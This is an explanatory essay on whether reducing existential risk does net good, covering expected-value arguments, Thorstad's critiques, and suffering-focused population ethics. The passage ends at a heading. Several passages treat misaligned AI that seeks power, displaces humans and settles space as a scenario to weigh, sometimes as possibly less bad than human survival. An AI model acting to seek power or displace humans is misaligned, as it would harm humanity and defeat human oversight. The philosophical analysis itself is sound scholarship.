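# Does reducing existential risk do net good? The considerations that decide it and how to weigh them

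## The question and why the answer is not obvious

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out, or survive but permanently lose most of the value its future could have held. Some of these risks are natural, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) judged that most of the danger comes from human activity, especially future technologies in biology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. He reported that people who had examined the matter typically put the total risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, but added that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement.

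Bostrom and other philosophers have argued that reducing existential risk should come before almost every other altruistic aim. Their argument is based mostly on how large the future could be. It also depends on the future being good, which is a separate and disputed claim.

### The standard argument

Stripped down, the argument for preventing human extinction has four steps.

1. The future may hold vastly more lives than the present does.
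2. Those lives would be good on average.
3. Human extinction would prevent them.
4. So even a small cut in the risk of extinction has enormous expected value.

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Estimates of the number of future lives support step 1. Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there would be 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, even if nobody leaves the planet. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) estimate 10¹⁴ future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. Their estimate rises to 10³⁶ if biological humans settle the Milky Way, and to 10⁴⁵ if digital minds (minds run on computers, which may have experiences that matter morally) do so.

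The larger scenarios dominate the expected number of future lives even at low credences. A credence of one in ten thousand that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the total by itself. Pessimism about survival doesn't reduce the total much, since a 50 per cent chance of no future only halves it.

Step 4 multiplies the number of future lives by the reduction in risk. Bostrom multiplies his 10¹⁶ lives by a reduction of one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, and gets 100 million lives. Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on the far future with spending on insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. In their smallest scenario, $100 spent on preventing extinction would match the nets if it lowered the risk by only 2.5 parts in 10¹⁶.

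Now write the argument as a formula. Let Δp be the reduction in the probability of extinction, N the number of lives that survival would make possible, and v the average value of one of those lives, on a scale where a good life counts as 1 and non-existence as 0. Then

expected gain = Δp × N × v.

Only the third term, v, can be negative. If v is 1, Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk is worth 100 million good lives. If v is −0.1, the same reduction does as much harm as the loss of ten million good lives. Step 2 therefore determines whether the effect is good or bad on balance, while the other steps determine its size. Larger estimates of N don't resolve step 2, because they increase the gain if v is positive and the damage if v is negative. The numbers that make extinction seem so important therefore also make a mistake about step 2 more harmful.

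Bostrom discusses step 2 only briefly in his paper, although much depends on it. He supposes that people's lives usually have significant positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He presents this as a simplification that others could relax. He also says that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition, though he thinks it reasonable to suppose that most would be.

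That supposition concerns persons. If other beings count too, v has to average over every being whose welfare matters and who exists because humanity survived, including farmed animals, wild animals carried to other planets and digital minds. People could all live happily in a future whose average is negative. (The formula also sets the value of a world without humanity at zero, and that is a further assumption. Somebody else might turn up.)

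### Longtermism, extinction and s-risks

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a chief moral concern. Greaves and MacAskill defend a strong form, on which those effects are the most important feature of what people do today. They suggest that the far future begins about a hundred years from now. The case for this view needs a moral premise as well as large numbers of future lives. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state that premise in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*: how much an event matters does not depend on when it happens.

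A longtermist can accept all of that and still reject step 2. If the far future matters enormously but would be bad on average, longtermism gives a reason to try to improve it, but not to make it more likely to happen. The dispute over whether reducing existential risk does net good is largely among people who agree that the far future matters.

Extinction risk, the risk that humanity dies out, is narrower than existential risk. Bostrom counts three kinds of existential catastrophe besides extinction. Humanity might stagnate permanently before reaching technological maturity, reach maturity in a dismal and irreparable form, or reach it in good shape and ruin its prospects afterwards. Greaves likewise finds in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that defining existential catastrophe as extinction leaves out outcomes that worry analysts at least as much.

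This difference matters to whether reducing existential risk does net good. Preventing a dismal maturity improves a future that has humanity in it, and hardly anybody objects to that. Preventing extinction, however, makes any future with humanity in it more likely, including the dismal ones. Most of the literature on this question is about extinction, and an argument that works for one kind of risk may fail for the other.

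The bad futures that matter most in this debate involve s-risks, or suffering risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything on Earth so far. Anthony DiGiovanni explains in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that such suffering could be a by-product of some large project or the result of deliberate cruelty by beings with great resources. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) says that discussion of humanity's prospects tends to jump between extinction and utopia, skipping the cases in which humanity survives and things go terribly. Reducing extinction risk may also conflict with reducing s-risks. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers extinction and astronomical suffering together partly because measures against one risk may increase another.

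### Crucial considerations

So the standard argument has a premise that could be false, and if it is false, the conclusion reverses. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) gives reasons to expect that a little more research won't settle the matter. He gave this talk at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

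He asks the audience to picture a hiker in a forest with a map, a compass and a supply of water. The hiker is making sensible adjustments, such as refining the direction of travel and working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load. Then the hiker notices that the compass magnet has come loose, so the needle could have turned by any amount. All the earlier work on reading the compass more accurately is now worthless, and more of it would not help.

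Bostrom calls a discovery of this kind a crucial consideration, meaning an argument or fact that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort once we take it into account. For utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare that results, he defines it more strictly as one that radically changes the expected value of reaching some high-level subgoal.

Subgoals are useful because nobody can calculate total welfare from scratch. Bostrom compares the problem to chess, where a player cannot follow every line of play to checkmate, so the player looks some moves ahead and scores the resulting position on rough features, such as who has more pieces and whose king is safer. In public policy, economic growth and employment serve as similar stand-ins for what people ultimately care about. Bostrom suggests avoiding existential catastrophe as a subgoal for utilitarians, though he allows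 that it could mislead them. If there were a large risk of some hell-like scenario, he says, it might be better to accept slightly more existential risk to make that scenario less likely.

Several crucial considerations can bear on the same subgoal and point in alternating directions, which Bostrom calls a deliberation ladder. These cases are harder to handle than a single crucial consideration. His main example is whether to fund research in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. Part of the reasoning comes from *Engines of Creation*, by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler.

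1. Nanotechnology could bring great benefits in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. Fund it.
2. It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, which would pose an existential risk. Do not fund it.
3. If the technology is possible, somebody will almost certainly develop it sooner or later. When responsible people hold back, irresponsible people get there first, and the danger grows. Fund it.
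4. The responsible people are already ahead. More money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare. Do not add funding.
5. Hardly anyone is preparing, and hardly anyone will until a massive project is under way. A project that starts earlier starts from a lower technical base, so it takes longer, and that means more years of serious preparation. Push as hard as possible.
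6. Superintelligent machines or ubiquitous surveillance might arrive first and remove much of the danger from nanotechnology. Those technologies carry grave risks of their own, but humanity will have to face them anyway, and nanotechnology would not reduce them. It is better for nanotechnology to come later. Oppose extra funding.
7. Opposition would antagonise scientists whose help matters for more specific safety work, where a small group has a better chance of making a difference than it has with a national research budget. Do not oppose the funding. Befriend the scientists and try to influence how they do the work.

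Bostrom's slides include an eighth step, which he left blank. Someone who stopped at step 4 would have reasons to hold back money, while someone who stopped at step 5 would have reasons to spend it urgently.

A reader can dispute individual steps, and step 5 in particular needs some strong assumptions about when people start to prepare. The example is instructive because it shows what kind of argument reverses the conclusion. Only the first two steps compare the benefits of nanotechnology with its dangers. The later ones concern what would happen anyway, when and in what order it would happen, and what this particular group of people could change. Someone who asks only whether nanotechnology is a good thing would miss these later considerations.

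The conclusion about preventing extinction can also change with each new consideration. Survival would allow a vast number of good human lives, which is a reason to prevent extinction. But survival might also bring far larger numbers of suffering animals or digital minds, so perhaps preventing extinction should not be a priority. If humanity disappears, however, some other civilisation or an uncontrolled AI might settle the same region of space and treat such beings worse, so perhaps it should be a priority after all. There are probably further considerations that could change the conclusion again.

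### Why impartial aims attract reversals

Most people who want a healthy family, a decent career and some time off do not find every few years that their whole plan works against those goals. Bostrom suggests several explanations for the difference.

One explanation is experience. Billions of people have pursued ordinary human aims and received a great deal of feedback, so the basics, such as the need to eat, are known. Evolution may also have shaped human preferences to fit opportunities that human minds can exploit. The utilitarian's concern extends to distant galaxies, billions of years and civilisations far more advanced than any that people have met, and nobody has experience with those. For the question of extinction, this looks like the most serious of his explanations, because nobody alive now will find out whether the future they helped to save was worth having.

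The goal of doing net good can also be hard to understand in a way that personal aims rarely are. The universe may be infinite and already contain infinite amounts of happiness and suffering, in which case it is unclear how any action could change the total.

Timing also matters, because humanity may be fairly close to a turning point in its history, such as the creation of superintelligence. Bostrom thought in 2014 that people were close enough to begin to see the forces that would shape the long-term future, but too far away for it to be obvious what to do about them. Such a turning point matters more to a utilitarian than to someone with ordinary preferences, since few people value living for a billion years a million times more than living for a hundred.

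His last explanation is that thinkers have only recently found the concepts that reveal these considerations, and have not finished using them. Unlike the others, this explanation gives some reason to expect discoveries to slow eventually. If they did, the absence of further reversals would be some evidence that the conclusions had become stable.

The same problem affects small decisions. Bostrom imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that colleagues no longer have to type in every address. This would ordinarily count as a small improvement with no obvious downside. But if its main effect on the far future is to bring advanced AI slightly closer, before anyone is ready for it, the secretary may have made the world worse in expectation. Bostrom also treats it as an open question whether faster economic growth is good overall. If that is hard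 to determine, then whether human survival is good overall also needs checking.

### The factors that decide it

The exchange that shaped the debate began with *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz. They took the far future to be a primary moral concern, granted that it was not obvious whether preventing extinction would improve it, and concluded that on most consequentialist views it would. DiGiovanni replied that the expected value is not robustly positive, partly because they had given too little weight to moral views that prioritize preventing suffering. Neither side proposed making extinction more likely, and DiGiovanni explicitly argued against doing so. The two sides disagreed about how confident we can be that the expected value is positive, and so about how much weight preventing extinction should get among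 the ways of improving the far future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought it should probably have a prominent place, while DiGiovanni found other work more promising.

Between them they raised most of the factors on which the sign depends. Several also appear in Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists*, a catalogue of open problems in longtermist strategy. The factors are:

- how much suffering counts against happiness
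- how many animals the future will hold, farmed and wild, and whether their lives are worth living
- whether digital minds can have experiences, how many there will be and how others will treat them
- what those who control the future will want, and how far that overlaps with what is good
- whether competition between AI systems, with none able to dictate to the rest, will drive the outcome away from what any of them wants
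- how likely the worst futures are, and how bad
- who would settle space if humanity did not, whether AI systems, another species from Earth or aliens
- considerations that nobody has thought of yet

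## Stating exactly what is compared

A fuller formula than Δp × N × v no longer sets the value of a world without humanity at zero, and it makes room for whatever else the work achieves:

value of the effort = Δp × (H − W) + S.

Δp is still the reduction in risk. H is the expected value of the world if humanity survives, W is the expected value of the world if humanity does not, and S is the value of the side effects.

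H is an average over all futures in which humanity survives the danger in question, including terrible ones and ones in which something else kills everybody three centuries later. Strictly, it should be an average over only the futures that the effort itself saves. Those may be worse than the average future in which humanity survives, since a society that barely avoids a man-made plague is probably careless about other things too.

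W covers the same stretch of space and time as H, so anything that would be the same either way cancels out of H − W. Pain on a distant planet cancels out if nobody will ever reach it, but not if humans might one day relieve it, a possibility that Brauner and Grosse-Holz take seriously.

Suppose a pessimist puts H at −10. She thinks that if humanity dies out, there is a 50 per cent chance that space stays empty, which is worth 0, and a 50 per cent chance that some crueller civilisation settles it, which is worth −40. Then W is −20 and H − W is +10. An effort that raises the chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point is worth +0.01, even though the future it protects is bad. If she keeps H at −10 but puts the chance of other settlers at only 10 per cent, W rises to −4, H − W becomes −6, and the same effort does harm.

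### What each catastrophe leaves behind

The term "existential catastrophe" covers several versions of W. The table gives illustrative values for a pessimist who puts H at −5 and ignores the possibility of aliens.

| What happens | Who could shape the future afterwards | W | H − W |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complex life dies | Nobody | 0 | −5 |
| Only humans die | Perhaps a new technological species, after millions of years | −3 | −2 |
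| AI systems displace humans and persist | The AI systems, almost at once | −10 | +5 |
| Civilisation collapses and recovers | Humans, perhaps with worse values | −7 | +2 |

This person should welcome work against the last two catastrophes and regret work against the first two, while holding the same view of humanity's prospects throughout. An optimist who puts H well above every value of W gets a plus sign in all four rows. So the type of catastrophe affects the sign most for people who already doubt that the human future is good.

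Real hazards do not fit neatly into single rows. A repeat of the asteroid impact that ended the Cretaceous period would more likely belong in the second row than the first, because that impact apparently killed every land mammal heavier than five kilograms but left smaller ones alive, including the ancestors of humans. The online essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that other species would probably survive an engineered pandemic that killed every human, so that too would more likely belong in the second row. The same essay argues that a nuclear war might kill most people but probably not everybody, which puts it mainly in the fourth row.

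AI is the usual example for the third. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put together the moral view most hostile to preventing extinction that they could think of. They concluded that even this view would probably favour preventing extinction by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers), because the AI would settle space as well. This argument works only if the AI's future would be worse than the human one, and DiGiovanni thinks, very tentatively, that the AI's future might contain slightly less suffering. If W in the third row is −3 instead of −10, that row's sign flips too.

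The difference between the first two rows can also matter to an optimist. If a later species would do everything as well as humans, the death of humans alone would mean a long delay and the risk that no such species evolves. In that case, hazards that would also kill most other animals deserve extra attention. If the later species would achieve only a tenth as much, the outcomes in the two rows are nearly equally bad.

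### Side effects

Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine a button that lowers the risk of extinction and does nothing else, so S would be zero for it. Actual programmes have other effects, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz think include two kinds of benefit.

One is fewer lesser catastrophes, meaning events that kill hundreds of millions of people and bring down societies without ending the species. Pandemics and nuclear wars are far more likely to do this than to kill everyone, so work against the extreme cases prevents many of the others. After a collapse, the survivors might develop advanced AI in an arms race over scarce resources. Their values might also be worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz take this point from the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Recent social progress is unusually promising by historical standards and nobody understands well what drives it, so nobody can be confident that it would resume.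 Their rough calculation puts the long-term benefit from preventing lesser catastrophes at about half the benefit from preventing extinction. (Anyone who gives collapse its own row, as in the table, must leave it out of S or count it twice.)

The other benefit is coordination and peace. Monitoring for new pathogens, for example, can make governments less afraid of bioterrorism. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the worst outcomes short of extinction to involve war and arms races, so they think this benefit should appeal even to people who care mainly about preventing suffering. They admit that narrowly targeted projects, which often seem more cost-effective because they are more neglected, probably do less for peace than broad ones. They also exclude AI from the first benefit, since misaligned AI is more likely to cause extinction than a lesser catastrophe.

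DiGiovanni accepts that coordination is good and that it raises the value of work against extinction. But he argues that people who choose projects for their effect on extinction will probably not choose the ones that do most to prevent lesser catastrophes. Many longtermists rank risks by how likely they are to kill everybody, so they give AI the highest priority, and AI is the case where the first benefit is missing. He thinks someone who mainly wants more coordination should promote it directly. He adds that, for those who give suffering priority, a lesser catastrophe has one advantage, because it slightly lowers the chance that humanity ever acquires the technology for suffering on the largest scale. Even so, he finds it potentially promising to prevent the catastrophes that would most damage global cooperation.

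These positions are compatible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are right to include S when judging whether a given project does net good. But to choose which project to fund, a funder has to compare S with what the same money would achieve if spent directly on coordination, and S, as a by-product, will often be smaller.

### Size and sign

The sign of the fuller formula depends on H − W, as it did on v before, unless S has the opposite sign and a larger magnitude. Much of the criticism of the standard argument is about the size of the result rather than its sign. The philosopher David Thorstad, the most persistent critic of the argument on this point, assumes in his calculations that the future is good and that nothing of value follows extinction.

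Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The future is then worth

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent per century this comes to 4v, the value of four centuries, however long the Earth stays habitable. At 0.1 per cent it comes to 999v.

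Halving this century's risk from 20 to 10 per cent, with the risk in later centuries unchanged, adds ten percentage points to the chance of surviving this century. Survival secures v now and an expected 4v later, so those ten points are worth 0.1 × 5v = 0.5v. If the risk were 2 per cent in every century, surviving this one would secure 50v, but halving this century's risk would add only one percentage point, which is again worth 0.01 × 50v = 0.5v. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, so removing it completely is worth v, the value of a single century.

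This lowers Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives. If his reduction of 10⁻⁸ applies only to this century, and every century holds a billion lives and carries a 20 per cent risk, the expected future holds 5 × 10⁹ lives and the gain is 10⁻⁸ × 5 × 10⁹, or 50 lives. Higher estimates of the risk in every century make the danger sound more urgent, but they also shorten the future we can expect if we survive this century.

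Assuming that later centuries are worth more strengthens the case for reducing existential risk less than one might expect. Thorstad assumes that a century's value grows with the square of its distance from the present. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 49,950v if the risk is 0.2 per cent per century, but only 4.5v if it is 20 per cent, where v is the value of the present century.

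Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, notes that estimates of future lives usually assume people will fill whatever space they have, even though fertility is falling. Global fertility has dropped from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and most developed countries have been well below two for decades. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill's smallest scenario has several thousand times as many future people.

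Extrapolating present fertility rates over many centuries gives weak evidence, and Thorstad advises caution about it. He also leaves digital minds out of this estimate, which is a large exception because programmers could create digital populations that want to expand. A future with few humans and very many digital minds would differ from the standard picture in composition as well as size, so the population argument can affect whether reducing existential risk does net good.

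### The time of perils

Defenders of the standard argument usually reply that the risk will not stay constant. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries.

Thorstad agrees that this could rescue the argument if the dangerous period is short and the later risk tiny. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.01 per cent per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving it. Humanity then has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the second century and reaching a safe period worth about 10,000v, so the cut is worth about 0.02 × 0.8 × 10,000v, or 160v. If the danger lasts for twenty centuries, the same cut is worth about 3v.

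Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. Some writers expect humanity to grow wiser, but he finds no detailed account of how wisdom would reduce risk so much, so quickly. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk fades. Thorstad objects that the danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas most of the real danger comes from new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates that existential risk over the next century is one in ten thousand from all natural causes and one in six overall.

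In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period. That is a serious gap, because many people who work on existential risk have this route to safety in mind. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, breaks it into 18 premises, including that some AI systems will seek power, that well-aligned AI can remove every other major risk, and that the lives of future animals will not be too bad. He thinks it is reasonable to have a low credence that all the premises are true, and that a case resting on this route alone would depend on a probability below 1 per cent. That figure is only a loose judgement, because he calls the premises placeholders and assigns no probabilities to them.

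The defenders' argument can work even if lasting safety is unlikely. *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes recurring dangers, such as nuclear war, from one-off transitions, such as the creation of superintelligence, and suggests a 5 to 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. If the safe scenario above has a 10 per cent chance and a permanent risk of 20 per cent has a 90 per cent chance, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16v, compared with 0.1v under the constant-risk model alone. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, another online reply, relies on the same kind of averaging. One commenter there objected that the argument has changed and now needs a technology powerful enough to eliminate all other risks, which people who don't believe in superintelligence will not grant.

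The objection is fair, and the 5 to 10 per cent is admittedly a guess. But the credence in lasting safety would have to fall below about one in a thousand to bring the result close to 0.1v again, and so much confidence about distant centuries seems hard to justify. Thorstad has shown that a high risk today does not by itself make mitigation enormously valuable, but not that the value of mitigation is small.

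In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on public health, which he assumes would buy 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing existential risk. He includes the chance that later events cancel the benefit of reducing the risk. A catastrophe may destroy the civilisation that the money saved, or, if humanity has died out, a new civilisation may evolve or arrive from elsewhere. Assuming that humanity will settle space, he finds that reducing existential risk is the better use of the money as long as the chance of such an event stays below about 1.3 per cent per century. Thorstad recalculated this with settlers who spend a thousand years on each new planet before moving on, and the threshold fell to about 0.15 per cent.

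Tarsney concludes that someone who simply maximises expected value should usually favour the far future, but that on some plausible views of the world the case for doing so depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. He also assumes in his model that all intelligent civilisations are equally good, so the arrival of a new one cancels the benefit of saving humanity. If the newcomer would be much better or much worse, its arrival belongs in W and can change the sign.

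Even the length of the future can affect the sign of H, because long futures count most in the average. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of lasting five more centuries, each worth +1, and a 10 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 centuries, each worth −0.1. The short future contributes +4.5 to H and the long one −100, so H is −95.5 even though things will probably go well.

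## Choosing how happiness and suffering count

Two people can agree on every fact about the future and still disagree about whether human survival would be good. Suppose both expect a future with 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, and both expect extinction to leave nothing behind, so W is 0. One thinks the happiness easily makes up for the suffering, while the other thinks nothing could, because the suffering is torture. H − W is then positive for the first person and negative for the second.

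Their disagreement belongs to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that ranks outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

### One future under several views

On the total symmetric view, the value of a future is all its happiness minus all its suffering, where a unit of each counts equally. The example comes to 100 − 1 = 99, so preventing extinction does a great deal of good. Someone with this view should want humanity to survive unless they expect suffering to exceed happiness, or expect something better to take humanity's place.

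On weak suffering-focused views, we multiply suffering by a weight w greater than 1. The example is then worth 100 − w, which is 90 if w is 10, zero if w is 100 and −900 if w is 1,000. A person who uses a weight of 10 still favours survival here, and in any other future with more than ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering.

The meaning of w, the weight on suffering, depends on the units. Suppose a unit of suffering is the amount that people would accept in return for a unit of happiness. Then the units already reflect how bad people find suffering, and a further weight of 100 is extreme. A weight of 100 is much less surprising if we instead compare an hour of the worst possible pain with an hour of the greatest possible joy. Two people who both say "suffering counts ten times as much" may therefore hold quite different views.

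Lexical views have no exchange rate between happiness and suffering. On these views, we compare outcomes by their suffering first and use happiness only to break ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Threshold versions apply this rule only to suffering beyond a certain severity. In the example, a threshold view can still count the future as good if the 1 unit of suffering consists of headaches. But if it consists of torture, the future is bad whether it contains 100 units of happiness or 10⁴⁰, and extinction that leaves nothing behind would be better than survival.

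Human extinction would not be better if something worse came next. Suppose human survival would produce 100 units of happiness and 1 of torture, while other settlers would produce 50 and 2 if humans died out. Someone with a lexical view should then prefer human survival, because it involves half as much torture. Someone with a weak view should also prefer it, whatever weight w they give each unit of torture, because the difference in value is (100 − w) − (50 − 2w), or 50 + w.

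On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive level. With a critical level of 5, a future of ten billion people at level 3 is worth −20 billion, even though every life in it is worth living. The average view, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, can work in the same way. If N beings whom we cannot affect have an average welfare of a, adding one being at level x changes the average by (x − a)/(N + 1), so the addition is good only if x exceeds a. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that the average view converges to a critical-level view when this background population is large enough, and argue that the actual background population may be that large.

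### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

The symmetric view has an implication that many people find very hard to accept, even though the view looks like the neutral choice. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this implication the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On the total symmetric view, for any world in which everybody is very happy and nobody suffers, there is a better world that contains only a much larger number of people who do nothing but suffer and a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

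Suppose the first world holds 10 billion people at welfare 100, for a total of 10¹². The second holds 100 billion people at −100, who together contribute −10¹³, and the rest of its people are at +0.01. If the +0.01 group exceeds 1.1 × 10¹⁵ people, the second world has the higher total.

DiGiovanni attributes the problem to a conflict with what he calls the Perfection Dominance Principle. Under this principle, world A is no worse than world B if no sentient being in A experiences anything bad and all of them experience arbitrarily great value, while B contains arbitrarily many sentient beings who experience only arbitrarily great disvalue, possibly alongside other beings.

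Weak suffering-focused views violate the principle too. With a weight of 1,000, the second world in the example needs about 10¹⁸ people with barely good lives instead of 10¹⁵, but it still ranks higher once it has that many. DiGiovanni takes this as a reason to adopt the stronger view that sufficiently intense suffering can't be outweighed.

This matters for extinction because he thinks the actual future may resemble a milder form of the second world, in which most beings do well or tolerably while astronomical numbers live in misery. How likely that is remains a factual question. But anyone who would refuse to create such a world should hesitate to call the average future good just because its total is positive.

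Defenders of the symmetric view can reply that every alternative also has implausible results. Arrhenius proved that several principles, each very hard to deny, cannot all be true together, so every view is inconsistent with at least one of them. DiGiovanni accepts this and concludes that we should be very uncertain between symmetric and suffering-focused views.

### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

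Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives such a threshold from premises that don't mention one. The premises imply that some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes the world worse, however many good lives are added with it. Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion, but asks what we would have to give up to avoid it.

The argument has two main premises:

- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
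- Enough lives that are not quite worth living can always outweigh the good of adding happy lives, however many and however happy.

It also needs three structural assumptions. For any two populations, one is at least as good as the other (completeness). If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z (transitivity). Adding the same unaffected people to both populations never changes how they rank (separability).

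1. Suppose that one tortured life were at least as good as some number k of lives not quite worth living. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be at least as good as 2k such lives, three at least as good as 3k, and ten billion at least as good as ten billion times k.
2. That contradicts the first premise. So a single tortured life is worse than any number of lives not quite worth living.
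3. Now add any number of happy lives to the world. By the second premise, there is some number n of lives not quite worth living that would make the whole addition bad.
4. One tortured life is worse than those n lives. Adding the happy lives with one tortured life is therefore worse still, and worse than adding nobody.

Giving up completeness weakens the argument only slightly. The first step fails, but the rest of the argument still shows that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, can never be outweighed. Ten billion is tiny compared with the 10²⁸ expected future people in an estimate Mogensen cites. Giving up separability would mean that the value of having children could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which Derek Parfit thought absurd. Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity.

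The two main premises remain. We could reject the first by accepting, as total utilitarians already do, that ten billion lives of unrelieved agony are better than some vast number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.

We could reject the second premise by holding that some lives are so good that no number of lives barely not worth living could outweigh them. For example, we could give each life one score for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and another for trivial pleasures and pains, and count the second score only when the first scores tie. A life barely not worth living scores zero on the first scale and slightly below zero on the second, so even a trillion of them could not outweigh one life with real meaning. This would matter a great deal if most animals have lives that are barely not worth living.

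Every response to the argument implies something that looks wrong, and which implication is easiest to accept depends on intuitions about lives that nobody has compared side by side. So the argument doesn't establish a threshold, but it does show that a threshold is more than an expression of gloom, since people who reject it also have to accept something that looks wrong.

### Objections to suffering-focused views

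Gradual changes in pain are a problem for any threshold. The online essay *Against negative utilitarianism* uses the example of scalding in boiling water. As the water is cooled a little at a time, the pain shrinks gradually to a slight inconvenience. If some of this suffering lies beyond a threshold, then at some point on the way down, no amount of the pain just below could outweigh the pain just above, and it is hard to believe that a fraction of a degree could matter so much.

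A defender can soften the jump by letting the weight of suffering rise without limit as the pain approaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is at intensity 100, and it takes 100s/(100 − s) units of happiness to outweigh a pain of intensity s. A pain of 50 then takes 100 units, a pain of 99 takes 9,900, and a pain of 99.99 takes almost a million, before the requirement becomes infinite at 100. The threshold still matters, however, because one pain at 100 would be worse than any number of pains at 99.99.

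Knutsson (2016) offers another way to avoid this problem in his reply to an essay by Toby Ord. On some versions of the view, additional happiness adds less value as total happiness grows. If the total value of happiness can never pass 1,000, then no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering that counts for more than 1,000, and no single degree on the thermometer is special. But this version has its own problems. Enough mild pains could also add up to more than 1,000, and the value of a happy life would depend on how much happiness exists elsewhere, which violates separability.

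Critics also suspect scope neglect, the tendency to react similarly to a large number and a far larger one. Perhaps we refuse to let happiness outweigh torture only because we can't imagine how much happiness a trillion good lives contain. DiGiovanni replies that other biases push us towards the opposite view. Evolution favours creatures that find their lives worth living however much they suffer. Much of what we accept suffering for, such as food or company, is valuable partly because it relieves other suffering, so we may overrate how well pure happiness compensates for it. People also dislike sounding ungrateful. Scope neglect affects how we judge suffering too, since nobody can imagine a billion tortured lives either. These biases should lower confidence on both sides, and it is hard to see why they would lower it much more on one.

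Suffering-focused views seem to favour an empty world, and this is the objection to them that bears most directly on extinction. The oldest form of this objection targets classical negative utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the least suffering. If that is right and we must always bring about the best outcome, we should end all sentient life at once if we can. Mogensen considers a similar implication the most serious drawback of the threshold view, because some future life will almost certainly fall below the threshold. He gives two reasons why the objection is weaker against this view. The threshold could be so low that perhaps nobody will ever reach it, and a ranking of populations doesn't by itself determine what anyone should do.

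The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* add that a threshold view concerns only terrible lives and good ones, so someone who holds it may also count killing, violated rights and frustrated desires as serious evils. Extinction through an engineered plague would involve all of these, but extinction because everyone chose not to have children might involve none. The Center also doubts that an empty world would be bad, and suggests that evolution has biased people towards existence almost no matter what it involves.

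Counting the harm of killing may not be enough to make extinction worse than survival. A plague that killed everyone would cause about eight billion deaths. If the future holds 10²⁸ people and one in a billion of them falls below the threshold, survival would bring 10¹⁹ tortured lives. Someone who considers a violent death and a tortured life comparably bad would still have to judge survival worse, unless humanity would prevent more suffering than it caused, for instance by helping wild animals or keeping out a crueller civilisation. This conclusion does conflict with common sense, but how much depends on facts about the future as well as on the moral view.

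Mogensen is also unconvinced by Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", which seems to support a threshold. In it, the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one neglected child, and some citizens leave when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with them because using a child in this way is wrong, and it could be wrong even if the city's happiness outweighs her misery. His reaction fades when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country, and that the city's happiness no longer depends on her suffering but would be lost if anyone worked to save her. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that the child's misery, though horrific, is mild compared with the worst possible suffering, and that destroying a happy city might be bad for separate reasons. A fairer test would be whether to create the city and the child together when nobody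 yet exists.

### If creating happy people is no benefit

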